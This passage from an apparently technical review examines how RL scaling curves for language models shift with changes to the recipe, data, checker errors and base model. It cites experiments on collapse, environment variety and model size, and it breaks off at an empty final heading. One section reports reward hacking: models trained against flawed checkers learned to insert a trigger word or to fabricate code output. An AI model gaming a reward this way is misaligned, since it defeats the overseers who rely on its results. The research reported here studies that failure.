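The recipe changes affected efficiency. To compare it, Khatri and colleagues gave every variant the same average ceiling and refitted the curves. B was then 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the variant with the DAPO loss. If the midpoints were equal, the DAPO variant would need about 16% more compute than ScaleRL to reach 90% of the total gain. Because the ceilings were forced to be equal, any small difference between the true ceilings also affects B.

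One likely reason for the disagreement is that several parts of ScaleRL protect against the same fault. Rounding errors distort the ratio, and a loss that clips the ratio tightly is sensitive to that distortion. A developer can fix the rounding or use a more tolerant loss, and doing either leaves less to gain from the other. Khatri and colleagues report that fixing the rounding gives large gains with GRPO and DAPO losses but makes little difference to the 8B model under ScaleRL. That fix alone had already raised the baseline to 0.61, which is also the ceiling of the finished recipe.

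The baseline's ceilings are also less reliable. Most of those comparisons ran for only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because the baseline became unstable after that. The fit leaves out the first 1,500 hours, so it uses only about 15 measurements, which end well short of twice the compute at ScaleRL's midpoint. In runs this short, a recipe that is slow or starting to fail can easily look like one with a low ceiling. Some of the rise from 0.52 to 0.61 may therefore be an efficiency gain that the fit counted as a higher ceiling, A.

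Researchers therefore classify these choices differently. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists loss design and precision under efficiency, and data, checker quality and context length as factors that can raise the ceiling. The slides from Khatri and colleagues list loss and precision as factors that affect the ceiling. Each classification matches one half of the ScaleRL experiments.

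### Is the ceiling a property of the model?

If the performance ceiling depended only on the model, a forecaster could estimate it once and ignore later changes of recipe. The best evidence that it does comes from *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 4,096 mathematics problems. Some runs used only fresh answers, and others made several updates per batch. Once each version was stable, the runs reached similar peak scores. In a separate test, the team started RL from three versions of a smaller model, each first trained on worked solutions from a different leading model. All three ended at about the same level.

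However, one of Zheng and colleagues' variants trained stably and still did worse. It divided each answer's contribution by the answer's length, as GRPO does, which biases the update. Stable training therefore doesn't guarantee that a recipe reaches the model's best level. Zheng and colleagues compared peak scores on 90 competition problems and did not fit ceilings, so they could have missed small differences.

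In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) raised the fitted ceiling without changing the starting model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and fitted the same sigmoid as Khatri and colleagues. In a new recipe, a second copy of the model wrote easier problems related to the unsolved theorems, and a third copy judged whether those problems were relevant and clearly stated. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher than with the best ordinary RL recipe. When they refitted the curve to half the data points, the ceiling varied by only 1.1%.

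With the ordinary recipe, the model never proved 1,346 of the theorems in 4 million attempts. With the new one, it proved almost 10% of them within 8 million attempts. The budgets differ, but the model had made steady progress on these theorems under the new recipe from the start. The new recipe also creates new training problems, so it changes the data as well as the algorithm. Whether the gain came from the data, the algorithm or both, the model could learn to prove more theorems than the ordinary recipe's ceiling suggested.

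Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO for its high ceiling, but it did worst of the three ordinary recipes that Bailey and colleagues tried on formal proofs, because the model's answers quickly lost variety. The measure partly explains this, because Bailey and colleagues counted a theorem as solved if the model proved it at least once during training, which rewards variety more than an average success rate does. Still, the best loss for ordinary mathematics was not the best for formal proofs.

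The ceiling therefore depends on the model, the data, the limit on answer length, the batch size and the measure of success. When all of these stay fixed, recipes without serious faults may have nearly the same ceiling, as the ScaleRL variants did. A fitted ceiling is better read as a lower bound on what the model can achieve, since a better recipe may exceed it.

### How runs break down

A recipe change can also make a predictable run collapse. When Zheng and colleagues removed the correction for mismatched probabilities, training failed rapidly and the variety of answers dropped sharply. Their model needed both clipping and a method that keeps the same experts active during generation and training in the runs with several updates per batch.

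In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how outdated answers and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, together cause training to collapse. They used plain GRPO to train Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table shows how many updates each run made before it collapsed. The results were identical for both models.

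| Updates between refreshes of the generator | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the product of the learning rate and the refresh interval, but the timing of the collapse depends only on the learning rate. With a refresh every 16 updates, cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ delays the collapse from update 32 to update 160. Cutting it further to 10⁻⁷ prevents the collapse, at least for as long as Song and colleagues trained.

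The runs that collapsed often improved first, on validation problems as well as training problems, so a forecast from a curve fitted at update 100 could look excellent even if the run fails at update 160. Song and colleagues also tracked how closely successive updates pointed in the same direction, but near the stability limit this measure rose only shortly before the collapse. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a similar failure with answers that were ten updates old. A few answers came to dominate the updates, and then training reward and validation accuracy both fell abruptly.

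The numbers in the table don't transfer to other recipes. With Qwen3-8B, collapse took twice as many updates at the same learning rate. The Llama runs collapsed after 64 updates with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and answers up to eight updates old. ScaleRL used the same two settings with a different model, loss and batch size, and its longest run lasted 7,400 updates.

Other warning signs depend on the recipe too. Khatri and colleagues had linked instability to cut-off answers, but with their larger batch, training stayed stable with up to about 7% of answers cut off, because each update still contained enough complete ones. They also found that variety fell at nearly the same rate per step with batches of 768 and 2,048, although the larger batch led to much better results on other benchmarks. A fall in variety alone therefore doesn't predict a poor result. Some newer methods try to prevent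 collapse by adjusting the clipping limits during training. *BAPO* (2025) adjusts them to preserve variety, and *Stale but Stable* (2026) adjusts them as answers become more outdated.

### When an old curve can be reused

The simplest case is a change that saves compute by the same proportion at every stage. Faster generation software is an example, if it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a new version of the invented recipe from earlier needs half the compute to reach every score. C_mid then falls from 10,000 to 5,000 GPU-hours, while A and B stay the same, and the new recipe reaches 0.52 at 20,000 GPU-hours instead of 40,000. A forecaster can check for this pattern with a short run of the new recipe. On a logarithmic compute axis, a single sideways shift should line up the two curves.

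A change in B already rules this out, because the compute saved then depends on the score. The DAPO variant's handicap, for example, grows from 16% at 90% of the total gain to about 26% at 97%. The old ceiling may still be usable, but the forecaster has to refit B and C_mid. A higher ceiling also makes a curve steeper even when B stays the same, so it helps to know which constant changed before comparing slopes, as Epoch AI did with ScaleRL and GRPO.

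A developer needs an entirely new fit, with data well past the new midpoint, when the new recipe uses longer answers, a much larger batch or a method that creates its own problems. A new loss or number format also requires a new fit if the old recipe was close to instability, because that instability may have affected the old fitted ceiling. If the old recipe was stable and the model, data, batch size and answer length stay the same, the ScaleRL variants suggest that replacing one part will probably change the ceiling by no more than about two percentage points. The developer still has to run the new recipe long enough to check whether it stays stable.

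## What happens when the data and environments change

Changing the training data can change the scaling curve even when the recipe is fixed. Pretraining laws usually measure data in tokens, but the number of problems is a poor measure of RL data because a problem's value depends on how hard it is for the model being trained, whether the checker scores it correctly, how much it differs from the other problems, and how often the model has already trained on it.

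### Problems that are too easy or too hard

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains both correct and wrong answers is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

| Success rate on the problem | Groups of eight that are mixed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
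| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

A set of problems that suits one model can be nearly worthless for another. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters did as well when trained without the hardest problems, using about 45% of the training steps. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that too many trivial problems wasted compute and stalled learning in RL on a trillion-parameter model.

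Developers can sometimes still get a training signal from problems a model already solves. The method in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) makes an easy problem harder by having the model continue from the start of a wrong attempt.

The mix of problem difficulty can also change the slope of a scaling law. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) fits power laws for how much RL training a model needs as problems require deeper reasoning. The exponent was 1.33 with a curriculum that included easier problems first, 1.70 with a uniform mix and 2.36 with difficult problems only. Doubling the depth therefore multiplied the training needed by about 2.5, 3.2 and 5.1, respectively. All three mixes followed a power law, so a good fit for one mix did not show that its exponent would hold for the others. Khatri and colleagues likewise list the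 data curriculum among the choices that mainly change efficiency and leave the performance ceiling about the same.

### Environments, tasks and attempts

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three quantities that a count of training examples combines: the number of environments, tasks, and attempts at each task in each environment. It studies agents, models that use tools over several steps. In the mathematics and code experiments, each environment was a Python tool server. The servers differed in features such as which tools the model could call and whether variables persisted between calls. A new mathematics problem counted as a new task, not a new environment.

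In each sweep they increased one quantity 32-fold and held the others at 256 environments, 10,240 tasks or 8 attempts. They trained Qwen3-8B three times at each of six settings. Every run in the environment and task sweeps had 1,000 updates and about two million attempts, so more variety did not mean more training. They defined the error L as minus the natural logarithm of the success rate on held-out problems, and fitted a power law like those for pretraining:

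L(D) = L_min + K / D^α

D is the quantity that the sweep increased, and the reducible error is the part of the error above L_min. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

| Quantity increased | Range | Exponent (α) | Reducible error removed by a doubling | Removed by a 32-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 8 to 256 | 0.41 | 25% | 76% |
| Tasks | 320 to 10,240 | 0.26 | 16% | 59% |
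| Attempts | 1 to 32 | 0.11 | 7% | 32% |

Each percentage applies only to the part of the error that depends on that quantity. Doubling the number of environments does not reduce the error caused by having too few tasks or attempts, so the total error falls by less than 25%. The quantities also interact, since extra tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments.

In a separate comparison, He and colleagues gave two runs the same number of tokens and the same compute but divided the data budget differently. The runs' success rates differed by 14 percentage points. One run also had more detailed rewards, so variety may not explain the whole gap. Success rates generally leveled off within 1,000 updates, so more variety seems to raise the level at which a run flattens, not just get it there faster.

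The kind of variety matters too. For software engineering, He and colleagues trained on two sets of 64 environments. The set with 64 variants of one code repository gave a success rate of 18.0% on unseen repositories, while the set with eight variants of each of eight repositories gave 26.1%. In mathematics and code, changing only the random seeds within a fixed type of environment gave an exponent of just 0.07.

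A developer's statement that it has "scaled environments" is hard to interpret because the phrase has several meanings. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use it for collecting more attempts on a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds another source of variety: the harness, the software through which a model acts. Studies that add tasks or environments often keep the harness fixed.

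### How far the exponents transfer

He et al. found that the exponents ranked in the same order in all 21 settings they tried, which covered three model families, two RL algorithms and five types of task. The values varied, and the published exponents for environments range from 0.35 to 0.46. Increasing the number of environments 32-fold would cut the corresponding error to 30% of its original value at 0.35 and to 20% at 0.46. The consistent order supports applying the ranking to a similar project, but the constants need to be measured again. However, one team ran all 21 experiments, with mostly the same training settings.

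They also fitted their law to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model at four times the largest compute in the fit. The prediction was 51.7%, and the measured rate was 51.3%. Spending nearly the whole budget on repeated attempts gave 42.9%. The accurate forecast is good evidence for modest transfer across model size and compute, but the test covered only mathematics and code. The largest run used less than 10^20 operations, about a million times less than a training run of 10^26.

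The published success rates also give reason to doubt the exponents. In a preliminary sweep with the same model and subjects, increasing the environments from 64 to 256 raised the success rate from 28.1% to 31.2%, whereas the slopes reported for the main sweep imply a rise from about 14% to 31%. Quadrupling the attempts from 2 to 8 in the preliminary sweep added 5.2 points, compared with 3.1 for quadrupling the environments and 3.0 for quadrupling the tasks. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main result, so even the ranking of the exponents needs independent replication.

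### The supply of environments and the limits of synthetic data

Real environments are scarce, so developers increasingly generate them with language models. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes one system that has produced more than 1,000 environments and a separate collection of 400. It concludes that adding environments gives log-linear gains, but the gains level off quickly if the environments are too similar.

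Variety can make up for a smaller number of problems. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares 25,000 real programming-contest problems with 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four types of environment. Llama 3.1 8B reached a higher pass@10 on a coding test when trained on the synthetic set.

He and colleagues measured how much synthetic data a run can include before performance collapses. They replaced more and more of the real data with synthetic data while keeping the total amount constant. They defined collapse as the point, past the peak, where the success rate falls 5% below the rate from training on real data alone, which is a milder failure than the word suggests.

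| Type of synthetic data | Value of one synthetic unit in an equal mix (real unit = 1) | Synthetic-to-real ratio at the peak | Ratio at collapse | Synthetic share at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.71 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 90% |
| Tasks | 0.54 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 77% |
| Attempts | 0.34 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 58% |

Their explanation is that outside checks constrain synthetic environments, tasks and attempts to different degrees. A synthetic environment is a program, so running it exposes many faults. A synthetic task only needs an answer that a checker can verify, and its difficulty may drift from that of real tasks. Attempts generated by the model tend to reinforce its existing habits.

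A law fitted while most of the data are real could fail to predict a later peak and decline. Which type of data is best also depends on price. Generating an environment cost about 23 times as much as generating a task. At the costs measured for software engineering, the best way to spend the budget was to increase environments and tasks at nearly the same rate.

The generator can also run out of new structures. For the test at higher compute, the law recommended 500 environments, but the generator could produce only 384 with different structures. He et al. made up the difference by placing existing structures in different worlds.

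### Repeating the same problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested the effect of repeating training data. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on subsets of a mathematics collection, repeating smaller subsets more often so that every run processed the same total number of examples. They also preserved the mix and order of difficulty. Repeating the data up to 25 times did not significantly worsen performance on held-out problems, although at 25 repetitions the model saw only 4% as many different problems as in the run without repetition. At 100 repetitions, the model clearly overfitted.

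Both this result and the finding that more tasks help fit a simple picture in which new problems matter little until the model has trained on the old ones a few dozen times. In the task sweep by He and colleagues, the average task came up about 25 times in the run with the most tasks and about 800 times in the run with the fewest, although in varying environments. Tan and colleagues found repetition harmless only up to roughly the low end of that range.

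The limit of 25 repetitions is unlikely to be universal. Tan and colleagues tested only mathematics, and a stronger model would solve the easy problems sooner and learn less from each repetition. A forecaster who extends a run on a fixed set of problems should check how many more times the model will see each one, because the early part of the curve can look normal even if the extension goes well past the safe range.

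### When the reward is wrong

Checkers can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports how common both errors are. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were equal to the reference answer but written differently. For 28.5% of sampled software engineering tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests.

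Random errors in test results can do little damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and inverted all the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of groups inverted, the final score was within one percentage point of training without errors, though the 95% interval included a loss of almost three points. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so the inverted 20% cancels an equal share of the correct 80%, leaving 60% of the signal on average.

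Other errors did more harm in the same study. Flipping 10% of individual test results at random lowered the best score from 0.90 to 0.85. When a 4-billion-parameter language model replaced the tests as the judge of the code, the best score was 0.70.

A wrong reference answer is a different kind of error because it rewards the same mistake every time the problem comes up. Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were correct. They removed these and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest until it stopped improving. It scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower than the same model trained on correct answers. The average drop was only 1.5 points when 10% of the answers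 were wrong.

False positives that a model can learn to trigger are the most dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add decimal numbers, using a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly. But the checker then accepted nearly everything, so the groups of sampled answers no longer contained both accepted and rejected ones, and learning stopped. According to Gupta and Joshi, pass@1 levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a correct checker.

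When the trigger word was "python", pass@1 fell to 0.6% because the model had learned to write Python-like code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic. The checker's error rate at the start of training predicted these outcomes poorly, because a model that seldom uses the trigger word causes few false positives. By contrast, when the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as a model trained with a correct checker.

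Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model. Gupta and Joshi also found no studies of checker errors in agent training, although agents' environments offer more ways to exploit a checker.

### Which changes shift the curve and which change its slope

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a checker's random errors affect GRPO in a simplified model with one problem. The outcome depends on J, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has a J of 0.7. If J is above zero, the model eventually learns to solve the problem, as it would with a perfect checker. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse.

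The two kinds of error have different effects late in training. Let w be the probability of a wrong answer after t updates, and let η be the learning rate. With no false negatives,

w ≈ 4 / (η² J t²)

False positives alone multiply the number of updates needed to reach any low error rate by 1/√J. At J = 0.7, that is 20% more updates, which shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. With false negatives, the error rate w falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the number of updates. Ten times as many updates then reduce the error tenfold instead of a hundredfold, which halves the slope.

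This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With a perfect checker, the standard deviation becomes very small when nearly all answers are correct, so dividing by it amplifies the few remaining differences. If the checker keeps rejecting some correct answers at random, the standard deviation stays large and the amplification disappears.

Training budgets are finite, so a delay can still lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the code experiments by Rad and colleagues with J at 0.3, scores were 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The late advantage that the theory predicts for false positives did not appear in these short runs.

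Together with the other experiments, this suggests the following effects on a curve of performance against compute:

| Change in the data | Most likely effect |
|---|---|
| Up to about 25 repetitions of each problem | Little or none |
| Random false positives | Sideways shift |
| Random false negatives | Shallower slope late in training |
| Different mix or order of difficulty | Different slope, often with a similar ceiling |
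| More varied tasks or environments | Higher ceiling |
| Wrong reference answers | Lower ceiling |
| False positives that the model can trigger | Early plateau or collapse |

The evidence for a lower ceiling fits results from outside RL. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (Han, Saria and colleagues, 2026) found that removing information from the training data of language, image and speech models raised both the number of examples the models needed and their lowest achievable error.

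As with recipe changes, a forecaster can reuse the old curve only if the change in data shifts it sideways and leaves its ceiling, A, the same. Developers usually buy or generate new data to get more variety or more accurate rewards, and either can change the ceiling. If the ceiling changes, the old value of A no longer applies, even with the same recipe and model.

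## What happens when the model is larger or better pretrained

Developers often change the base model between runs, even when they keep the recipe and data fixed. Because RL on a large model is expensive, they would like to predict its results by fitting a curve to runs on small models. In the published experiments, small-model runs predicted fairly well how fast a larger model's error would fall, but not its performance ceiling.

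### A scaling law for model size

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test. They carried out 63 RL fine-tunings on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models share an architecture, and the main runs used the same GRPO settings. Their "test loss" L is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong, not the cross-entropy loss of pretraining. It followed the law

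log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters and C is the RL compute. E(N) sets the height of the line for a model of that size, and k(N), the learning efficiency, sets its slope. If k is 0.10, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.10), or 0.79. The law has the same form, with nearly the same slopes, when the number of training examples replaces compute, because the two are roughly proportional for any one model.

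Larger models had steeper slopes, but with diminishing returns:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N0/N)

K_max is the limit that the slope approaches as models grow. The slope is 50% of K_max when N equals N0, 75% at 3 N0 and 90% at 9 N0, so the second tripling in size adds less than the first. For the base models, N0 was about 13 billion parameters, so these three sizes are about 13, 39 and 118 billion. The slope for the 72B model was about 85% of K_max, and Tan and colleagues had no larger Qwen2.5 model on which to test the rest of the curve.

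The table applies the fitted law to the base models. The pass rates are measured averages over three runs, and the other columns are calculated from the fitted constants.

| Parameters | k(N) | Share of error removed by ten times the compute | Pass rate after RL | Points gained over the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.005 | 1% | 6% | 1 |
| 3B | 0.025 | 6% | 14% | 5 |
| 7B | 0.047 | 10% | 29% | 8 |
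| 14B | 0.070 | 15% | 39% | 11 |
| 32B | 0.096 | 20% | 51% | 12 |
| 72B | 0.114 | 23% | 56% | 13 |

The 72B model improved more than twice as fast as the 7B model when measured by the share of error removed, but only 1.6 times as fast when measured in percentage points. Part of the large model's advantage therefore comes from the choice of measure. A ten-point gain removes a fifth of the error when the error starts at 50%, but only a ninth when it starts at 90%.

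The same ambiguity appears in much stronger models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports the results of RL on two models, measured on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. The Pro model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 at a cost of $2.6 million, and the Flash model's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7 at a cost of $0.9 million. Flash gained more points, but each model removed about a third of its errors.

### How well small models predicted the largest

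Tan and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the models up to 32B and predicting the slope of the 72B model. They did this for the base models and for the "instruct" versions, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and then repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3 models. The table compares the constants from these fits with a second set, fitted to the early part of every model's run, including the largest. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

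| Models | K_max (small models only / all) | N0 in billions (small models only / all) | Slope of the largest model, from small models only | Slope of the largest model, from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.152 / 0.135 | 17.4 / 13.1 | 0.122 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | 0.144 / 0.128 | 28.3 / 17.3 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 0.074 / 0.089 | 8.5 / 11.3 | 0.066 | 0.077 |

The predicted slope was 7% too steep for the Qwen base model, almost exact for the instruct model and 14% too shallow for Llama. For the Qwen base model, this error is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in compute. The constants themselves are much less certain. For the instruct models, leaving out the 72B model moved N0 from 17 to 28 billion parameters. The change in K_max happened to offset this at 72B, but would not at every size.

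However, predicting the 72B model's score from its slope also requires the height of its line, which has to be measured on that model because Tan and colleagues give no formula for E(N). The height also determines which model is better at a given compute budget. At equal compute, the 32B model at first did better than the 72B model because it could train for more steps. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that the best network size in Craftax did not grow steadily with compute.

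The law also allows the error to keep falling towards zero. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues therefore try an S-shaped curve with two constants for each model: the amount of error that RL can remove, λ, and the number of examples needed to remove half of it, D0. They fixed the rest of the curve using the smaller models, but had to fit λ and D0 to the 72B model's own data. Separate fits to the first 30% of each run show why these two constants are hard to predict from smaller models. D0 had no steady trend across sizes, and was about 3,600 examples for the 32B model and 5,900 for the 72B model. λ rose from 0.07 at 3B to 0.33 at 32B, then fell to 0.31 at 72B.

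This version also suggests why larger models have steeper slopes. If F is the error that remains after unlimited training and β is the steepness of the S-curve, the slope of log L at the midpoint is

k = (β/2) / (1 + 2F/λ)

Suppose RL can remove 10 points of error from one model, leaving 80, and 30 points from another, leaving 40. The slope is 6% of β/2 for the first model and 27% of β/2 for the second. The second slope is steeper because more of that model's error is removable, not because the model learns faster relative to its own total gain.

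### Predicting from the pretraining loss

Parameter count alone describes a base model poorly, because two models of the same size can have seen very different amounts of text. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen and colleagues used chess to control the amount of pretraining. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then trained them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves. Finally, they ran RL on puzzles, with a reward only if every move was correct. The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using four model sizes from 20 to 680 million parameters.

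At a given amount of RL compute, models with a lower pretraining loss nearly always had a higher pass@1. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.93 in size at 10^16 operations of RL and 0.99 at 10^20. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute also rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Shen and colleagues combined the two findings in a joint law:

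R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) log10(C_RL/C_ref)

L_pt is the pretraining loss, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_ref is 10^20 operations. The first term is the success rate at C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The fitted first term is

f(L_pt) = 0.031 + 130 e^(−12.85 L_pt)

so a fall in pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted success rate from about 14% to 24%. The effect on the slope is smaller. In their refits, ten times more pretraining text added a little under two percentage points to g, and ten times more parameters with the same text added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

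Shen and colleagues then left out one model size at a time and predicted its results from the others. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680M model, which was only 3.4 times as large as the next largest. They treat 4.8 points as the minimum error to expect for models above 680M.

When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was 1.9 points if they estimated the pretraining loss from model size and token count, and 1.0 point if they used the measured loss. The law predicted the height of a curve better than its shape. Without the measured loss, its forecasts for more than half of the runs fitted worse than a flat line at that run's own average. Shen and colleagues point out that some of the curves were nearly flat, which makes this comparison harsh.

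The relation between pretraining and slope did not hold on easy puzzles. The 200M and 680M models soon solved most of them, so their curves flattened and their measured slopes were small. A forecaster who saw only those slopes would have concluded that better models learn less from RL. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted the law to puzzles of intermediate difficulty and describe it as a local trend.

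Pretraining also affected the ceiling. For the 20M model, the only size with RL runs long enough to estimate a ceiling, fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 across ten pretraining checkpoints. A linear fit on pretraining loss explained 90% of that variation. All ten runs used the same parameter count and recipe, so neither can account for the difference.

To see whether the pattern holds for text, they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical and general text and ran RL from 14 checkpoints, taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Lower loss again went with higher performance after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. This is encouraging, but all the checkpoints came from one main run of one model, so the test doesn't show how model size matters. It also can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more text,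 because the two changed together.

### A larger model with a sixth of the RL compute

In the largest published comparison, Khatri and colleagues used ScaleRL to train both their 8B model and Llama-4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Scout outperformed the 8B model with one-sixth of the RL compute. The comparison leaves out pretraining, so it doesn't establish that Scout needed less compute overall.

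Both runs followed a sigmoid, but all three constants differed. Scout's ceiling was 0.710, compared with 0.610 for the standard 8B run and 0.645 for the 8B run with a larger batch. Its midpoint came at about 4,200 GPU-hours, compared with 2,500 for the standard 8B run, and its B was lower, at 1.65 compared with 1.92. Scout therefore learned more slowly relative to its total gain, but it overtook the smaller model because its total gain was much larger. A forecast using the 8B constants would have put Scout's ceiling 6 to 10 points too low.

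Findings about the recipe didn't fully carry over to the larger model either. Higher precision in the last layer made little difference to the 8B model under ScaleRL but improved results on Scout. A developer who tested the change only on the small model might have dropped it.

The best way to divide a compute budget between generating answers and updating the model can also change with model size. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters at equal compute and found that the best division depended on the model. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer answers and fewer updates. Small pilot runs correctly identified whether a setting favoured more updates, but choosing settings this way did not improve rewards in later validation runs. The study used few repeated runs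 and trained only a small set of added parameters, so it is stronger evidence that the division matters than for any particular division.

### Why a better base model learns faster

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong. A better base model finds correct answers more often, so it can learn from more of its problems with the same compute.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested very weak base models by starting RL from early checkpoints of a 1B model. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, from about 2% to 18%. But at checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs did not improve, depending on the random seed. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

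Agents show a similar pattern. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under four reward designs. Under all four, the 7B model learned faster and more smoothly and reached higher performance. When the reward depended only on completing the task, the 1.5B model struggled to make any early progress.

The signal also disappears when the model solves nearly every problem, which fits the small slopes on easy chess puzzles, so a stronger model benefits most from problems that are hard enough for it. Tan and colleagues trained every model size on the same problems, ordered by their difficulty for a 7B model. The 0.5B model's slope may be tiny partly because the problems were far too hard for it.

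The starting success rate only partly explains the results of RL. Shen and colleagues examined how RL changed the probability of individual chess moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. A model with a low starting success rate can therefore still learn, but the result is harder to predict.

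### Size, data and model family

Most comparisons of model size also change something else. Scout and the 8B model also differ in architecture and pretraining. The Qwen2.5 models share an architecture, but larger models in a family usually have a lower pretraining loss, so an effect that Tan and colleagues attribute to size could come from the lower loss.

Bansal and colleagues separated the effect of model size from that of pretraining data in a small experiment. They pretrained a 1B and a 4B model on the same 50 billion tokens, and a second 1B model on those tokens plus 10 billion more that were rich in mathematics. The 4B model scored higher on competition mathematics both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the original 1B model did. The extra mathematical text substantially increased the 1B model's gain from RL.

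This fits the chess result that the amount of pretraining text affects the slope more than model size does. It also limits what the signal explanation can account for. The 4B model found correct answers more often from the start, but its total gain was no larger when Bansal and colleagues trained until progress stopped. More frequent success may speed up learning without increasing the final gain.

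But the experiment also confounds model size with how fully each model was pretrained. By the Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, 50 billion tokens is more than enough for a 1B model but too little for a 4B one. A fully trained 4B model might have gained more.

Model family can matter as much as size. *OctoThinker* (2025) applies the same RL to two 3-billion-parameter base models. Qwen2.5-3B improved substantially on many different mathematics tests. Llama-3.2-3B barely improved overall and got worse on GSM8K, and its answers degenerated into repetition until they hit the length limit. A law based on parameter count alone would predict the same result for both models.

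Midtraining, an extra stage of training between pretraining and fine-tuning, can also help, but there is little evidence on how it interacts with RL. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a midtrained model began RL about two points ahead of a model without midtraining on a software benchmark and kept that lead for 20 steps. Neither model's score changed much, so the test was too short to show whether midtraining increases the gain from RL.

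### What carries over to a new model

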